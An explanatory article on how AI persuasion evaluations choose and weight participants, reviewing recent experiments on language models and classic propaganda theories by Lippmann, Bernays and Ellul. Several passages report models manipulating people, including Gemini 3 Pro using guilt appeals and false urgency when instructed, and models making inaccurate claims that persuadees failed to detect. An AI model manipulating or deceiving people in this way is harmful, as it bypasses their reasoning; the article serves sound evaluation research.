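# Choosing and weighting human test populations in AI persuasion evaluations

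## What does a persuasion evaluation measure, and why does it matter who takes part?

A persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the participants are usually adults who are paid a small fee to have a written conversation with it. AI companies, universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these experiments, mostly to judge whether a model could sway people in harmful ways. The main result is usually a single number, such as a change of 10 points on a 100-point scale. That number depends on the participants as well as the model, so the same model might have changed other people's views or actions more, or less.

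### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit participants and ask them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree with a statement, such as that the UK should raise the state pension age. This first rating is the participant's prior attitude. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to talk with a model instructed either to argue for the statement or, as a control, to chat about an unrelated topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with British adults, whose persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

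The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people exposed to persuasion minus that of the control group. If the exposed group's final average is 52 and the control group's is 42, the effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the scale.

A control group is useful even when every participant has given a "before" rating, because ratings can change without any persuasion. If both groups started at 40, the exposed group rose by 12 and the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because people answer a question a little differently the second time. Subtracting the control group's change from the exposed group's removes those 2 points and leaves an effect of 10.

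Random assignment makes the subtraction fair. Each participant has two possible final ratings, one for each conversation, but researchers see only one of them, so they compare groups instead. Because chance alone decides who goes in which group, stubborn and inattentive people end up in both in roughly equal proportions, and any remaining difference comes from the conversation or from luck.

The standard error estimates how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. With n people in each group and a standard deviation (how widely the ratings spread) of s points, it is about s × √(2/n). For 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval around our 10 pp is roughly 7 to 13 pp.

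Random assignment doesn't make the 1,000 people resemble the public, because it happens after recruitment and only divides the people who signed up into groups. If they all enjoy arguing with strangers online, both groups will consist entirely of such people. The comparison between the groups is still fair. The confidence interval doesn't solve this problem either, because it accounts for chance differences between the groups but not for how the participants differ from the public.

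Dropout can bias the comparison between conditions, even within the sample. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments and lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants after assignment. In two of the experiments, dropout differed between conditions. The researchers therefore recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about the missing participants and found that the AI was still more persuasive.

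### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, or wears it down, by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers evidence that the listener can weigh and reject. The paper treats deception, meaning deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

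Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect, which excludes manipulation.

The broad definition fits the standard experiment better because the experiment can't distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. A participant who moves from 40 to 50 adds the same amount to the average whether the statistic that moved them was sound or invented. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", although they are interested in manipulation. To study manipulation itself, they also counted how often messages from the model, Gemini 3 Pro, contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

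In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative cue when its instructions asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when it was only given a hidden goal to pursue. Yet the more manipulative version did not change significantly more minds on policy, which suggests that counting manipulative cues can't replace testing the model's effect on people.

The same experiments show that the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of control. The DeepMind control group flipped through cards that leaned towards one side of the question, so the measured effect is the conversation's effect beyond that of one-sided reading. This is a harder baseline to beat than a chat about an unrelated topic. In the health experiments, where participants chose between two food supplements, the cards worked unusually well and the model looked weakest. Akbulut and colleagues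 suggest that the cards' effectiveness may partly explain the model's weak showing. These results are not directly comparable with those of an experiment that uses a small-talk control, because the two measure different quantities.

### Attitudes and actions

A rating on a scale records an attitude, but campaigners and fraudsters usually want behaviour, such as giving money or signing a petition.

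The clearest experiment on money is the fourth by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Participants in the UK received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Of the 2,888 people in the analysis, 1,528 talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Another 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The remaining 341, the control group, had a neutral chat with an AI.

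| Conversation partner | Extra share of the £1 bonus donated, compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The bonus was one pound, so each percentage point is worth a penny. The model brought in about 21p more per person than the control chat, and the canvassers brought in about 7p more.

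That is strong evidence that the model affected how much these people gave in this setting, but weaker evidence about fundraising in general. The researchers had just given participants the pound, which may be easier to part with than their own money, and the canvassers had to type. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound and could no longer detect an effect from either conversation.

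Asking people about their attitudes is apparently not a substitute for measuring what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants could sign real petitions with their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

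With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, so I wouldn't treat these figures as proof that the two are unrelated.

Of the eight strategies, filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

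In the petition studies, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes shifted mainly among participants who did not yet support the cause, while signatures rose mainly among those who already did. Researchers have good reason to recruit sceptics, because their attitudes have more room to move on the scale. But this finding, which came from an exploratory analysis, suggests that a sample of sceptics would miss much of a model's power to get sympathisers to act.

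### From the sample to the public

The target population is the set of people the researchers want to draw a conclusion about, and it can be narrower than a whole country. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults who all held conspiracy beliefs about a recent attack on a political figure. The chatbot was built to talk people out of such beliefs, so a cross-section of the public would have been the wrong sample, because most people in it would not have held them.

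In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known chance of selection, as when researchers draw names at random from a complete register. AI persuasion experiments mostly use online panels, which are cheaper and consist of people who have signed up to take paid studies. All three Hackenburg teams recruited participants through the online panel Prolific.

Researchers can improve on a plain panel sample with quotas. A quota sample matches the population on a few traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity, without selecting people from it at random. For *Awareness of Appropriate Antibiotic Use in Primary Care for Influenza-Like Illness*, a survey of British attitudes to antibiotics, a panel company emailed 28,887 members to obtain 4,000 responses that matched the public on gender, age, ethnicity and region. The quotas set the number of women in the sample, but the women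 on the panel largely decided for themselves whether to take part.

A sample can differ from the population even on the traits that researchers check. An American survey, *Perceived impact of information signals on opinions about gluten-free diets*, used a panel whose members answer questions for gift cards and air miles. Women made up 50.9% of the sample and 50.8% of the population, but people over 54 made up 32.6% of the sample and 39.0% of the population. Quotas also don't control for traits that nobody measured, such as patience with chatbots.

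How much a mismatch between the sample and the public matters depends on moderators. A moderator is a participant trait, such as education or prior attitude, with which the persuasive effect varies. If a conversation moves everybody by 10 pp, any sample will give the right answer. But suppose it moves opponents of a policy by 15 pp and supporters by 5 pp. Even an experiment run without mistakes would give 10 pp if it sampled equal numbers of each, while a public in which four out of five people are supporters would move by only 7 pp.

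Country may be one such trait. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK, the US and India, and in 22 of 24 comparisons the Indian participants differed significantly from the British or American ones in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. But these tests compared raw rates of change rather than each country's gain over its own control group, so part of the gap could come from national differences in how people answer questions or give money, even without a model.

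### Three purposes, three kinds of participants

The easiest question to answer with paid volunteers is whether one model is more persuasive than another, because researchers assign people from the same pool at random to the two models, and anything peculiar about the pool affects both. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved participants by 11.76 percentage points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, although the researchers thought GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were considerably larger models.

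An unusual pool would mislead here only if some trait changed the gap between the models, for instance if graduates were persuaded more by one model and everyone else by the other. A related comparison, between AI and human persuaders, offers some reassurance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. However, they note that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently, and comparing subgroups of volunteers cannot test for that.

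To estimate how far a model would move a given public, researchers need to know the size of the effect and not just the ranking. The sample therefore has to resemble that public in every trait that moderates the effect, or researchers have to correct for the difference by weighting. They also need to know what share of the public would have the conversation at all. In the standard experiment, that share is fixed at 100% of the exposed group because researchers pay them to take part.

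Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of his 3,160 participants had access to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

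Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies. The comparison covers only one policy, and it can't separate the effect of hiding the chatbot's purpose from the effect of making it wait for its subject to come up. Still, the two figures make it hard to justify using the result of a paid conversation as a forecast for an electorate.

An average over the public can't show who is at greatest risk, however representative the sample. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of its members, 10 in each condition. With the same spread of 25 points as before, the standard error for that group is about 11 points, so a true effect of 10 pp would be indistinguishable from zero. Researchers have to deliberately recruit many members of such a group, as the conspiracy experiments did with believers.

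Persuasion evaluations also face an ethical constraint, because the people most vulnerable to harm are the last people on whom anyone should test a harmful technique. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. Their participants made choices about fictional investment funds and supplements, with a bonus of a few pounds or dollars at stake. This design can't show how someone deep in debt would respond to the same model if their savings were at risk.

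## Who has taken part in evaluations of AI persuasion?

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were volunteers from online panels. They also had to write coherently, agree to a typed conversation, and stay until the final rating. People who don't meet all of these conditions may respond to persuasion differently from those who do. The UK AI Security Institute's two largest projects document this selection process in detail, from sign-up to the last question.

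### The 2025 project

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the three studies behind *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* between December 2024 and May 2025. All participants were adults in the UK who were fluent in English. The researchers recruited through Prolific partly because earlier research had found that its members were better research participants than those of other platforms. That is a reason to trust their answers, but it doesn't make them typical of the public, since many people don't read every instruction carefully.

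To take part, people first had to write a few sentences about one thing they would change about the world and why. GPT-4 marked each answer 1 if it was coherent and 0 if it wasn't, and anyone with a 0 was excluded.

The test was easy. In the examples in GPT-4's instructions, a single sentence about eradicating malaria passed, and so did a wish for everyone to be poorer. "i love dogs and cats" failed because it doesn't answer the question. All the failing examples are in lower case, while all the passing ones start with a capital letter, so GPT-4 may have favoured people who type neatly, though probably not by much.

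The questionnaire also contained an attention check, a long question about news sources with an instruction partway through to ignore the question and select "Television or print news only".

After rating a policy, participants also had to explain their rating in detail and in their own words before starting the conversation. They earned their fixed fee after two exchanges about politics with the model, but they completed seven on average.

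The researchers describe their participants as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and say the sample did not represent the UK population. As a check, they reweighted their comparison of models to match the 2021 census on age, sex and education, and the results were substantively the same. They also asked participants about party support, political knowledge and trust in AI, but the census doesn't record these, so they couldn't use it to check whether the sample was unusual in those respects.

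### 76,977 responses from 42,357 people

The paper reported 76,977 participants, the sum of 29,560 people in the first study, 27,605 in the second and 19,812 in the third. But many people took part in more than one study, and the Prolific account numbers show that there were only 42,357 different individuals. *Science*, which published the paper, has since corrected it to describe 76,977 as the number of responses.

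The three studies had 34,620 more responses than participants. Someone who took part in two studies adds one extra response, and someone who took part in all three adds two. If nobody took the same study twice, between 17,310 and 34,620 people took part in more than one study, which is 41% to 82% of all participants.

The correction has little effect on comparisons within a single study, because the researchers still assigned people at random. But it does reduce the breadth of the evidence, which comes from 45% fewer people than the abstract suggests.

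It also means that many participants in the later studies had already taken part in an earlier one. At the end of each study, they learned in a debrief that an AI had written the messages to persuade them. This could have made returning participants more guarded. But those who chose to return may have been the ones who had enjoyed being persuaded, or at least didn't mind it.

One comparison suggests that this experience made little difference. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o appeared in all three studies and moved participants by 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 percentage points, respectively. If experienced participants were much harder to persuade, the model's effect should have fallen. However, the first figure comes from conversations about ten policies and the other two from conversations about nearly 700, and this change could have hidden a small effect of experience.

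### The 2026 project

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a revised and retitled version of the comparison of AI with debaters and professional canvassers. In it, 6,923 people, including the control groups, took part as persuadees (the paper's word for the people whom an AI or a human tries to persuade). They were fluent in English and had to pass a screener for engagement, which GPT-4 marked. They earned about £12 an hour.

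Human persuaders had to be online at the same time as participants, so the researchers ran the experiments only during a set four-hour window each day. They also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in text from a chatbot. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

In the three attitude studies, participants could return for more sessions, with a different issue each time within a study. These studies produced 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, or about four per person. In the donation study, each participant had one session.

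When some people take part in more sessions than others, they count for more in an average over conversations. Suppose 100 people have one conversation each and move by 6 points, while another 100 have seven conversations each and move by 14 points every time. The average over people is 10 points, but the average over conversations is 13. If people who are easily persuaded also enjoy the conversations more and return more often, an average over conversations will overstate the effect on a typical participant.

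The researchers' statistical model gives each participant their own baseline, so that four ratings from one stubborn person don't count as evidence of four stubborn people. It also adjusts for how many conversations the participant has already had. Neither adjustment would fully solve the problem in the example above, because both concern the level of people's ratings, not how far a conversation moves them. The AI's lead over human persuaders also held in participants' first sessions, where nobody counts more than once. This is more reassuring support for the comparison between AI and humans, but it doesn't show how large the AI's effect would be on people who would never return for a second session.

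The paper applies the phrase "UK-representative" to two of the groups doing the persuading, the 132 ordinary Prolific members who served as a baseline for human persuasiveness and the 1,154 who entered a tournament to find the most persuasive among them. The main text describes the people they tried to persuade as online survey participants who chose to take part, many of them in several sessions.

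This suits the paper's main question, because testing whether AI is more persuasive than an ordinary person requires ordinary people as persuaders. But a reader who sees the word "representative" could easily assume that attitude change was measured in a cross-section of the public.

The project also relied heavily on Prolific. Its tournament needed another 2,634 people as targets for persuasion, and the researchers say they recruited the largest samples their time and budget allowed. Because both projects used the same panel within a period of about 18 months, some people probably took part in both.

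| | 2025 project | 2026 project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including control groups | 42,357 | 6,923 |
| Results analysed | 76,977 responses | 18,978 conversations |
| Source of participants | Prolific | Prolific |
| Screener | Written answer, marked by GPT-4 | Engagement check, marked by GPT-4 |
| Repeat participation | Across studies | Within and across the attitude studies |
| Shortest allowed conversation | 2 exchanges | 2 exchanges |
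| Lost after assignment | 1.7% to 3.5% | 3.5% to 5.0% |
| Weighting to the population | As a check, by age, sex and education | None in the main models |

### What each filter removes

Survey panels exclude people who are rarely online and people who have no interest in earning money from surveys. It's hard to guess how this changes the results. Panel members are practiced at reading unfamiliar text and answering questions about it, so they may absorb more of an argument than someone glancing at a phone. That would make a model look more persuasive than it is for the wider public. But panel members are also familiar with experiments, and they may resist if they suspect that someone is trying to change their minds.

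The requirement to be fluent in English probably raises the measured effect, because people who struggle with the language would follow fewer of the arguments in an English conversation and presumably change their views less. A real campaign wouldn't have to use English, though, because current models can converse in many languages. The two projects can't show how much a UK resident's views would change after a conversation in Polish or Urdu.

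The writing screener has a more predictable effect. Somebody who types nonsense to collect the fee isn't reading the model's messages, so the messages can't persuade them. If one participant in ten behaves like this and the other nine move by 10 points on average, the measured effect is 9 points. Removing careless participants makes sense if the aim is to measure the effect on people who really talk to the model, but it makes the estimate too high if the aim is to predict the effect on a public in which many people would ignore the model.

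A writing screener can't distinguish people who don't care from people who find writing difficult. Someone with poor literacy may read a model's messages closely and still write an answer that GPT-4 marks as incoherent. There is no obvious reason to expect such people to be harder to persuade than others, and they could be easier.

Finally, some people dislike chatting with a stranger or a machine. People in the 2025 project learned from the consent form that they might talk to an AI, so those who distrust AI could leave before the study began. Losing them probably raises the measured effect, assuming they are also less willing to accept an AI's arguments. Hiding the partner's identity, as the 2026 project did, may reduce this problem, but it won't keep people who don't want a long typed conversation.

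Together, the filters make the experiment overstate the average effect by q × d, where q is the share of the target population that would not get through them and d is how many fewer points these people would move than those who do. For example, if q is 40% and d is 6 points, the error is 2.4 points. If the excluded people are easier to persuade, d is negative and the experiment understates the effect.

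These numbers are invented, because an experiment doesn't measure the effect on people it excludes. Weighting by age, sex and education doesn't supply the missing information either. It can give more weight to the older people who passed the screener, but they may be quite unlike the older people who failed it or never joined Prolific.

Researchers could learn something about the missing people by letting a random tenth of those who fail the screener continue. This would be cheap and would give a direct estimate of d for at least one of the filters.

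### People who left after assignment

Researchers know much more about people who leave after random assignment, because they have these participants' first ratings and group assignments. In the first study of the 2025 project, 3.5% of participants dropped out of the first conversation. The rate fell to 1.7% in the second conversation, perhaps because the least patient people had already left. It was 2.7% in the second study and 3.2% in the third.

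Dropout rates differed between groups. In the second study, 1.5% of the control group left before the final rating, compared with 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5. In the third, the rates were 2.0% for the control group and 4.5% for those assigned to Grok-3. If people quit because they disliked being argued with, those who stayed were easier to persuade than those who left.

To check this, the researchers replaced each missing final rating with the participant's first rating, which treats everyone who left as unpersuaded. In the third study, this lowered the effects of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 by only 0.3 to 0.4 points and did not change their order.

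Treating dropouts as unmoved isn't the worst case, because annoyed participants might have moved away from the model's position. But even if everyone who dropped out after being assigned to GPT-4.5 in the second study had moved 20 points away from its position, its effect there would have fallen only from 11.4 to about 9.9 points. So few people dropped out after assignment that they are a much smaller concern than the unknown number who never reached assignment.

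In the first two studies of the 2026 project, by contrast, the AI and control groups lost fewer people than the groups with human persuaders, possibly because the humans were slower to reply. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, while the AI took less than one second.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a method known as Lee bounds for their worst-case check, and the AI still had a lead. Suppose the AI group keeps 96 of every 100 people and the human group keeps 94. The AI group then has about two extra people per 100, who might have left if they had been talking to a human. The researchers don't know which two these are, so they remove the two people with the highest final ratings from the AI group and recalculate to get the lowest plausible estimate of the AI's lead. Removing the two with the lowest ratings gives the highest estimate.

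Long-term follow-ups lose far more people. In September 2026, the researchers again contacted participants in the attitude studies, a median of ten months after their conversations. Of the 4,055 participants, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the issues again. In the conversations with follow-up ratings, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

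People who answer a survey ten months later are presumably among the more committed members of a panel. But those who had talked to an AI were no more or less likely to return than those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers reweighted the results to account for those who did not return.

The one-month follow-up in the 2025 project can also be used to check whether returners are unusual. The immediate effect was 8.8 points among people who talked to GPT-4o in the first study and answered both surveys, compared with 8.4 points among everyone who talked to it in the same round. The returners therefore seem to have been about as persuadable as the rest, at least within a sample that had already passed all the earlier filters.

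### Whom the AI developers have tested

AI developers have used some people as targets of persuasion and others as judges of how persuasive a text is. Anthropic's 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, used participants as targets. Online workers rated their agreement with a claim, read one argument written by a person or by one of Anthropic's Claude models, and then rated their agreement again. Like the UK projects, the study measured the change in participants' own views, but its participants only read the argument and could not reply.

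In OpenAI's earlier tests, human raters graded the persuasiveness of replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some replies came from Reddit users and others from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported how the models ranked against the human writers.

A rater can consider a reply persuasive without ever having held the original opinion or given it up, so the method measures what people think would persuade somebody. It is quick, and a rater can grade many replies on subjects they have no stake in. But raters' traits matter in a different way from those of participants in a standard experiment. People with strong opinions might make a model look weak in an experiment that measures changes of mind, but they could still be good judges of an argument on a subject they don't care about.

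People may also misjudge what they read. In the 2026 project, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This doesn't show that people are equally bad at judging persuasiveness, but it suggests that researchers should check those judgements against actual changes of mind before relying on them.

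In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company monitors most closely. The Reddit comparisons predate that change.

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro also used people as targets. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms and divided them among nine studies, an average of about 1,100 per study. Anyone assigned to the model had to complete at least five exchanges with it, compared with two in the UK projects. This ensures that each person meets a reasonable amount of argument, but it is more demanding for people with little patience for chatbots. Afterwards, all participants had to watch a video explaining the study and pass a quiz on it.

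Google DeepMind had published some of these results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its safety tests. The later paper explains the method and adds counts of manipulative cues and detailed results for each subject and country. According to the paper, standards for such evaluations are still at an early stage, and some tests replace human participants with simulated users.

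Readers can't yet compare the developers' figures to tell whose model is the most persuasive. A model's rank among Reddit users depends on what the raters consider a good argument, while a change in belief depends on how firmly the participants already held their views.

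## What did the classic theories of propaganda say about audiences?

Much of the early work on propaganda came out of the First World War, when governments on both sides ran large campaigns to keep their own citizens fighting and to discourage the enemy's. Writers disagreed about which people are easiest to persuade, so each theory gives evaluators a different reason for choosing participants.

### Three books from the 1920s

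Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, opens *Public Opinion* (1922) with a remote island where English, French and German residents went on living as friends for six weeks after the First World War began, because the mail boat hadn't brought the news. He argued that people act on a picture of the world in their heads, which they assemble mostly from newspapers and other people's accounts, filling the gaps with stereotypes.

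On this view, susceptibility depends more on the issue than on the type of person. A farmer can check a claim about the harvest but not one about a foreign treaty, and the reverse may be true of a diplomat. But Lippmann did think some people were more vulnerable than others, and he believed that illiterate, underfed or mentally unwell people made up more of the audience than was generally assumed.

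Harold Lasswell, a political scientist, sorted wartime propaganda campaigns by audience in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927). Governments tried to stir up hatred of the enemy among their own citizens, keep their allies friendly, win over neutral countries and demoralise the other side. A message that worked on one audience could fail with another, and even at home, different groups needed different reasons to support the war.

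Edward Bernays, who made his living in public relations, argued in *Propaganda* (1928) that people take their opinions from the leaders of groups they belong to. He advised bacon sellers to get doctors to say publicly that bacon is wholesome, rather than only urging the public to buy it, because he expected patients to follow their doctors.

None of the three theorists measured how much a message changed its audience's views. Lippmann relied mostly on observation, Lasswell on the messages and organisation of propaganda campaigns, and Bernays on success stories from public relations, where he was looking for clients.

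### The hypodermic needle

Textbooks often group these authors under the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory, in which a message enters a passive audience like an injection and affects everyone in much the same way. If that were true, evaluators would get much the same result no matter whom they recruited.

The label is partly fair. Lasswell wrote about propaganda welding millions of people into a single mass, and Bernays described an invisible government that shapes the public's tastes and ideas. Both clearly thought propaganda was powerful, but neither thought it affected everyone the same way. Lasswell's four audiences and Bernays's group leaders would be pointless if it did, and Lippmann argued that readers each see the news through their own stereotypes.

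Later researchers did much to create the image of propaganda as a hypodermic needle. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described their predecessors as imagining a mass of disconnected readers and listeners, each responding directly to the message. This description contrasted conveniently with their own findings. In 1989, the historian J. Michael Sproule argued that this "magic bullet" theory was largely a myth about the propaganda critics of the interwar years.

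### Ellul's conditions for propaganda

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published the most detailed of these theories in 1962, and it appeared in English as *Propaganda* in 1965. Ellul treats propaganda more as a product of modern society than as a trick that a few powerful people play on everyone else. He counts public relations and much of civic education as propaganda.

He starts with the breakdown of small communities. Families, villages and parishes used to give their members settled opinions that outside propaganda had trouble changing. People who leave such groups have to judge everything for themselves, while living among millions of others who get the same news. Propaganda therefore needs a society of separate individuals who also form a mass. It also needs mass media under central control, because many independent newspapers and stations would keep any one source from dominating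 what people see and hear.

According to Ellul, modern parties and unions don't restore the old protection. They may shield members from a rival's propaganda, but they expose members to their own.

He then lists four further conditions:

- **A minimum standard of living.** Very poor people are too busy surviving to take an interest in general political questions, and many of them had no radio or television.
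- **Basic education.** People who can't read escape most propaganda. Those who can read but have not learned to judge what they read are, in Ellul's view, its ideal audience, and he puts them at perhaps 90% of the population.
- **A supply of information.** A story about American germ warfare in Korea means nothing to someone who doesn't know that there is a war in Korea.
- **Shared myths and ideologies.** Propaganda attaches itself to ideas that people already hold, such as progress or nationalism.

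These conditions apply mainly to what Ellul calls integration propaganda, which makes people fit into their society and accept its way of life. He thought agitation propaganda, which pushes people towards revolt, works well on the poor and uneducated. So he did not think the educated were more vulnerable to every kind of propaganda.

In Ellul's theory, information creates a need for propaganda. Someone who glances at the headlines each day collects thousands of unconnected items, many of them about disasters. The world starts to look frightening and incoherent, and the reader wants an explanation that puts everything in order, which propaganda offers. Ellul therefore thinks people half-consciously want propaganda and share some responsibility for it.

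He also believed that facts persuade people without staying in their memory. Someone who reads an article full of figures about American wheat will forget the figures and keep the impression that the Americans are amazing. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues may be a modern parallel, since each additional checkable claim in an AI's conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. But this pattern would also appear if people learned the facts and updated their views. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator could test participants' memory of the facts a week later and check whether those who forgot them still hold the new opinion.

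### Are intellectuals the most vulnerable?

Ellul's best-known claim is that intellectuals are especially vulnerable to propaganda. The three reasons usually given for this come from the introduction by Konrad Kellen, one of the book's translators. Ellul's own text supports two of them well but complicates the other.

| Reason in Kellen's introduction | What Ellul writes |
|---|---|
| Intellectuals absorb the most second-hand information, which they can't verify | People who read several newspapers with different views are more exposed than anyone to propaganda they don't notice |
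| They feel they must have an opinion on every important question | Citizens in general feel this need, except for a small minority who are usually the best informed |
| They trust their ability to judge for themselves | Educated people think propaganda has no effect on them, and this is one of their great weaknesses |

The second row matters for recruitment. Kellen's version suggests that the most knowledgeable people will be the most eager to accept a ready-made opinion. But Ellul, in his chapter on why individuals need propaganda, says that almost everyone in opinion surveys will give a view on complicated questions, and that the people who decline tend to be those who have thought about those questions most. His description of the reader overwhelmed by news also excludes the few intellectuals whose job is to be informed.

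Ellul himself writes elsewhere that "Intellectuals are most easily reached by propaganda", but he qualifies the claim, while Kellen's introduction does not. He calls high intelligence, broad culture, constant critical thinking and full, objective information the best weapons against propaganda. He thinks people are vulnerable when they get plenty of news and are sure of their own judgement, as many intellectuals are, without using the critical skills that might protect them.

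### What would count against Ellul?

Ellul made his theory hard to test by writing in the preface that "Ineffective propaganda is no propaganda." If a campaign fails to move anyone, he can reply that it was never propaganda in his sense.

He also rejects experiments on principle. He argues that propaganda surrounds people for years through every channel, so giving a test group a small dose does not reproduce it. He would presumably have said the same about a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot. Even Kalla's eight-week experiment changed only one of the many sources its participants used.

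This objection has some force against forecasts, because an experiment with one conversation can't show what a lifetime of coordinated messages would do. It is weaker as a defence of Ellul's claims about particular groups. If confident, well-informed people are more open to influence, the same argument should persuade them at least slightly more than it persuades others.

A third difficulty is that Ellul's remarks about education can fit almost any result. If graduates' views shift more than other people's, a researcher can blame the overconfidence Ellul sees in intellectuals, and if they shift less, credit the critical skills he calls the best weapons against propaganda. Testing the theory requires measuring these traits separately. Among people with similar scores on a reasoning test, those who follow more news and feel surer that nobody can manipulate them should change their views more.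 If several large experiments found that they changed their views less, or by the same amount, that would count against Ellul.

His evidence is largely historical examples. He reports that German research between 1933 and 1938 found propaganda ineffective in remote areas where people could hardly read. He also says that French intellectuals were the quickest to accept the Communist campaign about germ warfare in Korea. The intellectuals may stand out more because their beliefs were recorded than because they were easier to persuade. Intellectuals sign open letters and write articles, whereas a plumber who believed the same story probably left no record.

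At least one of Ellul's examples is wrong. He says that North Korea's Communists created an entirely new alphabet to teach people to read. The Korean alphabet dates from the fifteenth century, and the Communists' main change was to stop using Chinese characters alongside it. The mistake doesn't undermine his point that a state can use literacy lessons to spread propaganda, but it is a reason to check his other examples before relying on them.

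Kellen writes that Ellul never relies on statistics. Ellul says he rejects statistical methods for his subject but occasionally draws on existing studies. A writer in Times Higher Education found him insightful but also "a wild generaliser" fond of unsubstantiated assertions. It therefore seems fair to treat the book as a source of hypotheses.

Much of Ellul's argument concerns whom propaganda reaches, but a persuasion evaluation delivers the message to everyone in the exposed group, so even a careful experiment cannot by itself show which groups propaganda affects most in society. Suppose a campaign reaches 80% of regular newspaper readers and moves those it reaches by 5 points, while it reaches only 20% of other people and moves those it reaches by 10 points. Averaged over each whole group, readers move by 4 points and non-readers by 2. An experiment in which everyone sees the message would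 find 5 points for readers and 10 for non-readers, reversing the order.

An evaluator who wants to test Ellul's claim about society therefore needs to know, for each group, what share of people the message would reach and how much it affects those it reaches. Direct tests of the link between education and persuasion mostly concern this effect.

### What the surveys found

By the time Ellul wrote, American researchers had questioned whether propaganda was as powerful as the early authors believed. *The People's Choice* (1944), by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Interviewers visited a panel of 600 people every month from May to November. They interviewed other groups of the same size only once more after the first survey, to check whether the monthly visits were changing people's answers.

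The researchers classified only 8% of the panel as converted, meaning that they changed sides. They classified 53% as reinforced in the choice they had already made and 14% as activated, meaning that undecided people came to support the party their background would have predicted. People who followed the campaign closely had mostly made up their minds early. Those who decided late or changed their minds tended to be less interested and more often mentioned that another person had influenced them.

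The 53% figure for reinforcement may overstate the campaign's effect. Every voter in the county lived through the same campaign, so the study had no control group. Someone who preferred the Republican in both May and October counts as reinforced, but might have stayed loyal without hearing a single speech. The study therefore gives good evidence that conversion was rare, but weaker evidence that the campaign kept the other voters where they were.

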